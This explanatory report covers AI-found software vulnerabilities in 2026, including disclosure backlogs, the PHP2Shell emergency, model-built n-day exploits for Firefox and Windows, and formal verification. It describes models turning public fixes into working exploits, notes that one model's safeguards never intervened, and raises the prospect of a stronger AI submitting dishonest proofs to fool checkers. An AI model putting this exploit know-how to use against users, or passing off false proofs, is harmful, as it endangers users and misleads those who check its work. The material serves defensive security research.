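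Mozilla eliminated one source of flaws by changing Firefox's design. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit properties. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could alter them, instead of repairing each case. The logs of the AI searches contain many attempts to escape this way, and Help Net Security reports that the change blocked every one.

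### Other well-kept programs

Chrome shows no sign of running out of flaws either. Google fixed a record 429 Chrome flaws in June (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). One update in late October fixed 52 more, four of them critical (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). In November, Security NEXT reported that Chrome 158 fixed 204 flaws, six of them critical.

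We can't tell from these totals whether Chrome has more flaws than Firefox. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves, so the published count depends partly on company policy. The Chrome totals also don't separate the results of successive AI searches.

The Linux kernel may be an exception. Linus Torvalds, who leads its development, saw signs in November that the surge in reports had peaked. This could mean that fewer flaws remained, or that reports had paused because researchers had worked through what the current models could find. The number of Firefox fixes also looked stable, at 60 to 70 a month in February and March, just before it rose to 423.

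The maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind many websites, patched two critical flaws on 21 October, according to EconoTimes. Security NEXT reported several more critical flaws in November.

Older methods may be running out of flaws to find in well-maintained programs, but there is little sign that the best current AI is. These programs still contain targets for an attacker with a better model than the defender's. Encouragingly, defenders found and fixed hundreds of serious flaws in a browser within months, so an attacker now has to find different ones.

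This took a lot of engineering work as well as access to a model. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's spring effort. 何 reports that security repairs took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering work by November, up from about 10% a year earlier, and that Anthropic and OpenAI provided their models for free. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, was still optimistic that AI was letting engineers fix flaws before attackers could use them.

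### Neglected programs

No comparable series of searches exists for software that few people maintain, so we have no evidence that its flaws are running out. We have good reason to think they aren't, because Opus 4.6 needed only 20 minutes to find a serious flaw in Firefox, which has had years of fuzzing and expert review. A program without that scrutiny should contain many flaws that are easier to find.

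John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs, a security company, told SC Media in April that no maker of industrial control systems or internet-connected devices had access to Mythos Preview. He expected attackers to concentrate on thousands of such products, rather than on browsers, once similar models became public. Many of these makers have no established process for finding flaws before releasing a product.

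A weaker AI would help these products most, because it can find the easy flaws they still contain and careful projects have already removed from their own code. But Holley doubts that access to AI is enough for small projects. According to index.vn, he thinks their main constraint is having enough people to deal with what the AI finds, while very large companies are moving thousands of engineers from other work to do this.

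## The delay between a fix and a protected machine

Holley's doubt about small projects applies to every step after a vulnerability search. An attacker can exploit a flaw on a user's machine until someone reports it, a maintainer confirms and fixes it, the project releases the fix, and the user installs it. Better AI speeds up some of these steps but does little for others.

In 2026, several organisations published figures for individual steps. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and what happened to them. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports how long finished Firefox fixes waited for a release and gives the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' computers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests a reply for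 volunteers to send when a report arrives.

| Step | Figure from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confirming the finding | outside firms had reviewed 17% of Anthropic's findings by November |
| First assessment by the maintainer | up to two weeks in the PHP Foundation's suggested reply |
| Writing the fix | two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview |
| Releasing it | a median of 19 days for 18 Firefox fixes |
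| Installing it | seven days until Autopatch has offered it to 90% of devices, and a forced restart on day 11 |

The figures come from different programs, so adding them up would be misleading. Firefox and Autopatch are also among the faster cases.

### How many Glasswing findings maintainers have fixed

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source programs. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the suspected flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports. Maintainers had fixed 629, which is 12% of those reported and less than 2% of all those flagged.

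Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had been passed to maintainers this way. Some of the rest were duplicates, but many were real flaws that nobody had yet had time to report.

The May figures in the table come partly from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list.

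| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported findings fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share is low partly because many of the reports were recent in November. But even if all 629 fixes belonged to the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, about 60% of those findings would still have had no known fix after more than five months, which is longer than the 90 days that finders conventionally wait before publishing a flaw. Some of the 60% probably need no fix, because Anthropic had sent about 70% of the early reports without review. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it.

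The two-week average for writing a fix is also less reassuring than it looks, because it can include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. As of May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious ones.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The larger count rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November.

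That is still about 23 fixes a week, while Anthropic's models added about 640 findings a week over the same period. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own reasons to criticise Anthropic, but the backlog grows by either count.

### Why reports wait

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview in May. Cornelißen reports that one low-severity flaw remained after hours of checking. According to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scan, accepted six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

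Unreliable severity ratings also create extra work. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who can't trust the rating has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because so many were arriving, and asked people to post them publicly. This saves the maintainers some work, but attackers can now read about these flaws before anyone has written a fix. The consequences could be serious if a reporter has underestimated a flaw's severity.

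Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects fix flaws reported to them. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 flaws found by Anthropic's models, including the much stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. It does not give the severity of the 2,100 flaws or say who checked the patches, so some may have been minor or only partly repaired. Even so, being able to change the code directly seems to have mattered more here than having the better model.

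Careful checking before a report also seems to help. Cornelißen reported 120 findings from his own small AI search to 15 open-source projects, each with evidence the maintainers could follow, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. But he chose the projects and published the figure himself, and a search that small doesn't overload anyone.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

The lines a fix changes show where the mistake was and what kind it was. For example, if the new code checks the length of an input, the old code probably failed on inputs that were too long. An attacker still has to work out how to reach that code and exploit the error.

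Developing an exploit from a published fix used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 n-days.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of this work the company's models could do. They first chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, a model received the changed code and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the maintainers' test for the flaw or the private bug report. The model had to write an input that crashed only the old version, and then an exploit that read a secret file the engine should not be able to reach.

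The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models had the machine instructions from before and after each fix, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. To succeed, an exploit had to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox flaws triggered | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered | Windows exploits |
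|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before users could have got the repaired version. Its eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, so keeping the source code secret gave Windows little protection against the strongest model. Secrecy may have helped more against the weaker model, but the Windows and Firefox flaws differed in kind, so the exploit results for the two aren't directly comparable.

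The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own. An attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, get people to visit a web page and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker already has some access to the machine.

### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

In October, Epoch AI tested a weaker model, the open-weight GLM-5.3, against the whole Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before the version that contains it comes out. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public on the day each Firefox version was released, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without any further action by the visitor.

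GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its safeguards never intervened. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total preparing and running the experiments.

Published fixes did not always give GLM-5.3 enough to build a working attack. In one attempt, it learned of a memory flaw from a fix and used it to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other defences still protected the file, so the model had to add several more steps. Every successful attack on the most recent versions also used a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Attacks of the same kind on later versions would need another way past those defences.

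Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, but it failed. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure shows that the Firefox result doesn't automatically carry over to other browsers.

### When a fix arms a weaker attacker

A published fix can let an attacker's AI exploit, within days, a flaw that it couldn't have exploited before. The four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured for open-weight models protects users only while the flaw is secret. A Glasswing partner may use Mythos Preview to find a flaw that GLM-5.3 would never have found, but after the partner publishes the fix, GLM-5.3 only has to understand the change.

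When the attacker has the stronger AI, publishing a fix reveals less to that attacker, who might have found the flaw anyway. The danger comes from the many more people who can now exploit it. In 2004, Rescorla weighed this harm against the benefit of disclosure. N-day exploits that are easy to build increase the harm after publication, and attackers running similar AI searches may also be more likely to find the flaw without help. His formula doesn't determine which change is larger, but both make installing the fix more urgent.

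Keeping quiet about flaws is therefore a poor answer. A defender with the weaker AI would leave the strongest attackers free to use them.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, show how the delays can add up. The flaws could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | an outside security audit raises one of the flaws |
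| August 2026 | a review by AI companies draws attention to both |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October | details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 28 October | journalists report break-ins through 24 firewalls |

The longest delay came from disagreement among the developers. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), they worried that each possible repair might break existing programs, create a new way to crash servers or require changes to many of other people's extensions. Few of the developers knew that part of PHP well enough, and nobody had shown that the flaw could let an attacker run code. Work on a fix stopped and restarted over several months.

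According to The Hacker News, researchers from OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif later reported that both flaws were dangerous. A defender whose AI can find a flaw but not exploit it may have trouble convincing others that the flaw is dangerous.

The flaws were due to be disclosed on 22 October, but details leaked two days earlier, The Hacker News reports. The PHP Foundation blamed the software company Chainguard for breaking the embargo, according to *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone running PHP to update immediately.

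Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Many operators first had to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). None of this requires an advanced AI, but it takes time when nobody has kept a list of which machines run which software.

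Many servers also ran versions of PHP that no longer receive regular updates. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as vulnerable. PHP released new versions to fix the 8.2 to 8.5 series, and operators running 7.4 to 8.1 could apply a patch themselves. OffSeq lists no fix for versions before 7.4.

### Feared and actual attacks on PHP

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. Somebody must have had the details earlier or found a flaw independently. Mass activity began soon after the fixes came out.

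Most of that activity seems to have been attempts. OffSeq's decoy servers, which record attacks but can't be broken into this way, received suspicious requests from nine internet addresses within 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the fix. A second kind of attack arrived a little over two hours after the release. An attacker could have built it from the published fix in that time, but the leak explains it at least as well.

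In late October, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Corvin (2026) then reported, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that hackers linked to China had used the flaw against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and entering a network linked to the US government. The firewalls contained PHP, possibly without their owners' knowledge, and owners of such devices usually have to wait for the manufacturer's update.

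By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because the emergency response may have prevented others. But the attempts before the fix and the compromised firewalls show that some of the danger was real.

### More than 100,000 flaws and the cost of haste

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, an average of about 315 a day and more than twice the total for 2025. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) also reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

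A rising count of known flaws is partly good news, since maintainers can't fix what they don't know about. But few organisations can test and install hundreds of fixes a month without mistakes.

In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Press reports linked them to hurried patching. The timing suggests a common cause, but the five organisations may have had different problems. If the reports are right, faster patching has begun to cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. That gives careful operators a reason to delay patches, which leaves attackers more time to exploit the unpatched flaws.

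### How many disclosed flaws attackers use

Attackers have so far used only a small share of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. One of the two, in the website-publishing program Ghost, let outsiders read the program's database. Cisco's security group Talos made the same general point in the title of its October report, "Discovery ≠ Exploitation".

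Even at a rate of 0.45%, attackers would use about 450 of 100,000 disclosed flaws. That rate is based on two of 442 flaws, which is too few for a good estimate, and Anthropic's findings may not be typical. Security companies can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and many of the 442 flaws have been public for only a few months.

The low share partly reflects how expensive exploits used to be. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of the 14 and gained full control of the machine through one rated unlikely. An organisation that patches only the flaws human attackers would have chosen may therefore leave open others that an AI can exploit for $2,000.

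Attackers may already be speeding up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found from statistics on disclosure and attacks that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. This is compatible with Talos's title, because attackers can exploit a few flaws much sooner while ignoring most of the others. It makes sense for defenders with limited staff to first patch the flaws attackers are already using, but they can't count on much warning.

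### Weekly releases

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. How much this helps depends on how long an attacker needs. Suppose fixes become public at random times, each ships in the next release, releases are R days apart and an attacker needs a days to build an exploit. If a is smaller than R, the average time during which the attacker has a working exploit and no user has the fix is

(R − a)² / 2R

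| Time between releases | Attacker needs two days | Attacker needs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| One week | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| One day | none | 3 hours |

The two attack times are the longest and shortest that Epoch AI's experiment allows. With weekly releases, an attacker who works four times as fast gains a little over a day. Releasing weekly instead of every four weeks takes about ten days away from either attacker. At this stage, frequent releases therefore leave an attacker with better AI less time than slow releases leave an attacker with mediocre AI.

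The calculation leaves out two delays. Mozilla tests some fixes for longer than one release cycle, and users need time to install each release. Some fixes never reach the versions people use. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security looked for projects that had fixed a flaw in their development version but not in a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that such cases were once very hard to find and are now easy, which helps both attackers and the maintainers who look for them.

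### Private fixes and automatic updates

Maintainers can also keep a fix out of the public code until the release is ready. This would have blocked the method GLM-5.3 used on Firefox, which depended on fixes that were public before users had them. Ament and colleagues recommend withholding fixes this way, and advise against publishing several together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

Secrecy about a fix ends when it is released, because an attacker can then compare the old and new versions, even without source code. It can also end earlier, because large open-source projects have to share a fix with the companies that distribute their software, and any one of the many parties involved can leak it, as happened with PHP. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents further weaken agreements to keep a fix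 secret, because they can build an exploit from scattered public clues. A project that develops a fix in private also gives up some of the outside testing that might reveal a bad patch.

Automatic updates shorten the delay after a fix is released. Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart. Windows Autopatch takes longer because it offers an update to a few machines first and then to more, which limits the damage from a faulty update. If everyone installed every update within an hour, the patch gap would nearly disappear, but one bad update could stop all the machines at once. The right speed depends on the flaw. For PHP2Shell, a short outage was probably better than a week's wait, while the fix for a minor flaw in a payment system can usually wait until it has been tested.

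### Which delays better AI can shorten

AI can already do much of the work of confirming a flaw, drafting a report and writing a first version of the fix. It can also copy the fix into older versions of the program and check which machines still run the unfixed code. A weaker model can do much of this because the flaw is already known. Trusting the result is harder, because a weaker model's patches are more likely to stop only the original attack. Someone who knows the code well has to review them, and such people are scarce.

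Other delays come from decisions that developers have to make. No model could have determined how many broken extensions the PHP developers should accept in exchange for safety, although a working exploit helped them see what was at stake. The Open Source Security Foundation's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that shared software needs lasting investment, not just emergency fixes. More paid maintainers would help a project at almost every step, whichever AI it uses.

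AI can speed up only part of testing. It can write and run more tests, but some faults appear only when an update is installed on thousands of differently configured machines, and observing those machines takes days.

Old equipment is the hardest to protect. Medical devices, industrial control systems and many internet-connected products accept updates only from the manufacturer or only during planned maintenance, and some have to run without interruption. If a manufacturer updates its device twice a year, a published flaw can stay open for months. An attacker doesn't need the best AI to exploit that flaw, and a better AI wouldn't help the owner install a fix that hasn't arrived.

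## Proofs, safer languages and isolation against an unknown attacker

Patching works only after someone has found the flaw, but a defender with the weaker AI can also protect code against flaws it has not found. It can prove that a kind of flaw is absent, use a programming language that rules it out, or build barriers so that an attacker needs more than one flaw.

### What a proof covers

This function returns item i of an array called a. The user chooses i, which can't be negative.

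```
if i < length:
    return a[i]
return 0
```

Formal verification starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. For this function, the specification could be that it reads only positions 0 to length − 1, for every array and every i. The proof has two cases. If i is less than length, the only read is at position i, which is in range. Otherwise the function reads nothing.

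On a 64-bit machine, i has about 18 quintillion possible values. No fuzzer could try them all, but the two cases cover every one. No value of i reads forbidden memory, so a better AI doesn't help the attacker. In the two-searcher model, a proof removes the out-of-reach flaws along with the easy ones.

A proof assistant, such as the programming language Lean, checks the proof. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules of logic. This check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a defender can use one written by an untrusted AI. The defender also knows when the AI has failed to find a proof, whereas a bad patch often looks like a good one.

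A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the specification above, so a useful specification would also require the function to return the right item whenever i is in range. The proof also assumes that length is the actual length of the array, which depends on the code that calls the function.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine's arithmetic. Suppose the programmer had written i + 1 ≤ length, which is equivalent to i < length in ordinary arithmetic. On a real machine, adding 1 to the largest possible number gives 0. If i is that number, the test would succeed and the function would read far outside the array. A proof that treats the machine's numbers as ordinary whole numbers would miss this error.

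### People test verified software

A proof about source code gives little assurance if the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, makes a mistake. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a compiler whose result differs from the others is probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

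One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in the unproved part of CompCert that first processes the source. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

The testers found no bugs in the proved stages of CompCert that optimise the code, even after about six years of processor time. This result is convincing because the same tool found 49 bugs in the corresponding stages of GCC and 75 in those of LLVM, both widely used compilers. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the part where the testers had found bugs.

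*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. According to passages quoted in Faria's *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), the bugs were in the specifications, in supporting tools, and in the thin layer of code between the verified part and the rest of the computer. The study also looked specifically for mistakes in the proved protocols, in work that took more than eight months, and found none. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification can promise too little or too much, for instance about whether a system may carry out the same request twice.

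### AI searches verified code

By April 2026, ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In a later version, shown in slides from Lean (2026), the user sets the size limit.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI search of this code. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent, Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the code almost 106 million times in about 19 hours.

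The search found no memory flaws in lean-zip's own code. It did find that the part that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered, uses the size given in a file without checking it, and crashes if that size is impossibly large.

The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. For a very large n, the sum wraps around to a small number, so the buffer is too short. This is the same mistake as i + 1 ≤ length. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because all of them assume that the runtime works.

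The experiment is weaker evidence for proof than the Csmith study. The author didn't run the same search on ordinary zlib, which might also have survived a night of it. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, and even a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. An attacker would instead send data that no normal compressor produces. Lean's own checks on memory use probably provided most of the protection against such data.

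Libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, had mistakes in its specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains three of those four. Two were errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. One used the wrong rounding constant, so decompressing zero did not give zero, and the other left out a step in encryption. The third was a false claim, inside a proof, that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit.

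Anyone who had tried to finish the proofs would have discovered the errors in the two specifications. The code was right where the specifications were wrong, so no valid proof could have shown that the code matched them, and a checker would have rejected the false statement. This contradicts Symbolic Software's warning that even complete proofs would have proved the code correct against the wrong definition. The errors survived because Cryspen's build system skipped these proofs by default.

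Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, sells security audits and is in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, written before the three errors became public, argued that bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified parts while large verified parts stayed free of them. This claim still fits the evidence about the running code, but not the evidence about the specifications.

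| Software | Specification or proof | Unverified part | Model of the machine, or runtime | Correctly proved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, wrong-code bugs | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A defender with a weaker AI can use this pattern to skip the proved code and focus on the specification, the unverified parts and the runtime. The attacker will look there too, so any flaw there that only the stronger AI can find remains as dangerous as before.

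### Faulty checkers and dishonest proofs

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two flaws in its kernel that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes. That flaw did not affect comparator, a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

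Ramana Kumar found the other flaw, which was in Lean's kernel and worked even through comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this flaw. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda, according to Lean's notes for 28 July.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different problem, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. One Lean function was meant to extract a piece of text from a given position. If the position was impossibly distant, the function's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Anyone who trusted the compiled result could derive a contradiction and use it to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a careful reader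 would have noticed that this one depended on the compiler. The developers removed the mismatch within five days.

A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger such a flaw. The danger is a proof from someone who might cheat, which could include an AI much stronger than the defender's own. Lean has at least four independent checkers, and running several of them makes cheating harder because a false proof has to pass each one.

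### Proofs that depend on unproved mathematics

Proofs in cryptography also typically depend on an unproven assumption. They show that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard because many capable people have failed to solve it, but a stronger AI may be able to solve it.

HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, had been public for researchers to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened it. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours later, according to the company newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. No system in use depended on HAWK.

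Anthropic's results of 30 November concern lattice-based encryption, which is much more widely used. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards depend on lattice problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Most of these standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the calculations faster. Anthropic's attack exploits this structure. The best earlier practical attacks had ignored it, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

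Structured lattices consist of components of size n. If the number of components stays fixed, the cost of the new attack on a quantum computer grows as

n^(O(log n))

or 2 to the power of some constant times (log₂ n)². When n doubles from 256 to 512, (log₂ n)² rises only from 64 to 81. Under earlier attacks the exponent roughly doubles. Making n larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

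At the sizes in use, however, the constants matter more than the rate of growth. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. Both standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength from more components rather than a larger n.

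The standards have therefore held. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US agency that sets them, wrote that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends combining two systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing software so that its owners can replace either one quickly.

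In the same research, Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind them. If a strong AI fails to break a system, that is some evidence that the system is secure, provided the AI's developer reports how hard the AI tried.

A valid proof can still lose its value if its starting assumption becomes doubtful. A well-known 2012 proof on structured lattices assumes that certain problems on "ideal lattices" are hard, but in June the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would rely on that assumption any more.

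On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the older cryptographic systems that now protect the internet. They withheld the details but said that the new standards did not share the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A defender with a weaker AI could not have found these weaknesses, and can replace the affected systems only after someone else has found the weaknesses.

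None of this affects a proof that a program never reads outside an array, which doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve.

### How far AI can extend proof

Verification used to take so much expert work that few projects attempted it. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) noted considerable disagreement about whether it could spread beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI now does much of that work. Besides lean-zip, Trail of Bits mentions Anthropic's complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean.

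Lean's kernel checks all those lines, so nobody has to read them, but someone has to read the specification and decide whether it covers what matters. The main theorem of lean-zip is a few lines long, while a specification for a whole browser would have to define everything a web page must never be able to do. Firefox, Chrome, the Linux kernel and PHP have no proof that covers the whole program, so most of the code in which AI has been finding flaws is still unverified.

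Smaller proofs can still help. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a company's account of its own work, reports that proving critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. A flaw that a search misses still prevents a proof from being completed if it contradicts the specification.

Proofs also suit code that keeps changing. If the maintainers recheck the proof after every change, the check fails as soon as someone introduces a flaw of the kind the proof covers. Flaws of that kind then can't accumulate from release to release, even if the weaker AI couldn't have found them by searching.

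A defender whose AI is too weak to write the proof can ask the owner of a stronger AI to write it, then check the proof on its own machines. If the owner supplied a patch instead, the defender would have to trust the owner's judgement or find someone able to review the code.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language gives every program a small part of this protection. Rust, for example, adds the range check to the three-line function even if the programmer forgets it. With such a check, the overflow in the password checker would stop the program instead of letting the attacker in. Rust's rules also stop ordinary code from using memory it has already released.

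Most of the fixes in Firefox 159 were for memory errors, so a safer language could prevent many of the flaws AI has been finding there. It would help less in the JavaScript engine, where OpenAI found several flaws, because the engine produces machine code while it runs and Rust can't check that code.

Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong person open a file. Symbolic Software found that a counter in hpke-rs, which is written in Rust, could silently return to zero. The library would then reuse a number meant to be used only once, which can expose encrypted messages. In a related library, a single malformed message could crash the program.

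Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for certain low-level work. A forum discussion started by weinzierl concerned the first published vulnerability from such a block in the Linux kernel, which appeared together with 159 vulnerabilities in the kernel's C code. One commenter put Rust's share of the kernel at 0.3%. If both languages had the same rate of flaws per line, Rust would account for about half a vulnerability out of 160, so one case is too little evidence to tell whether Rust is doing better or worse than C.

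The marked blocks do help a weaker AI search, because they show where memory errors are most likely. Models in Semgrep's test did much better when their search was narrowed in this kind of way.

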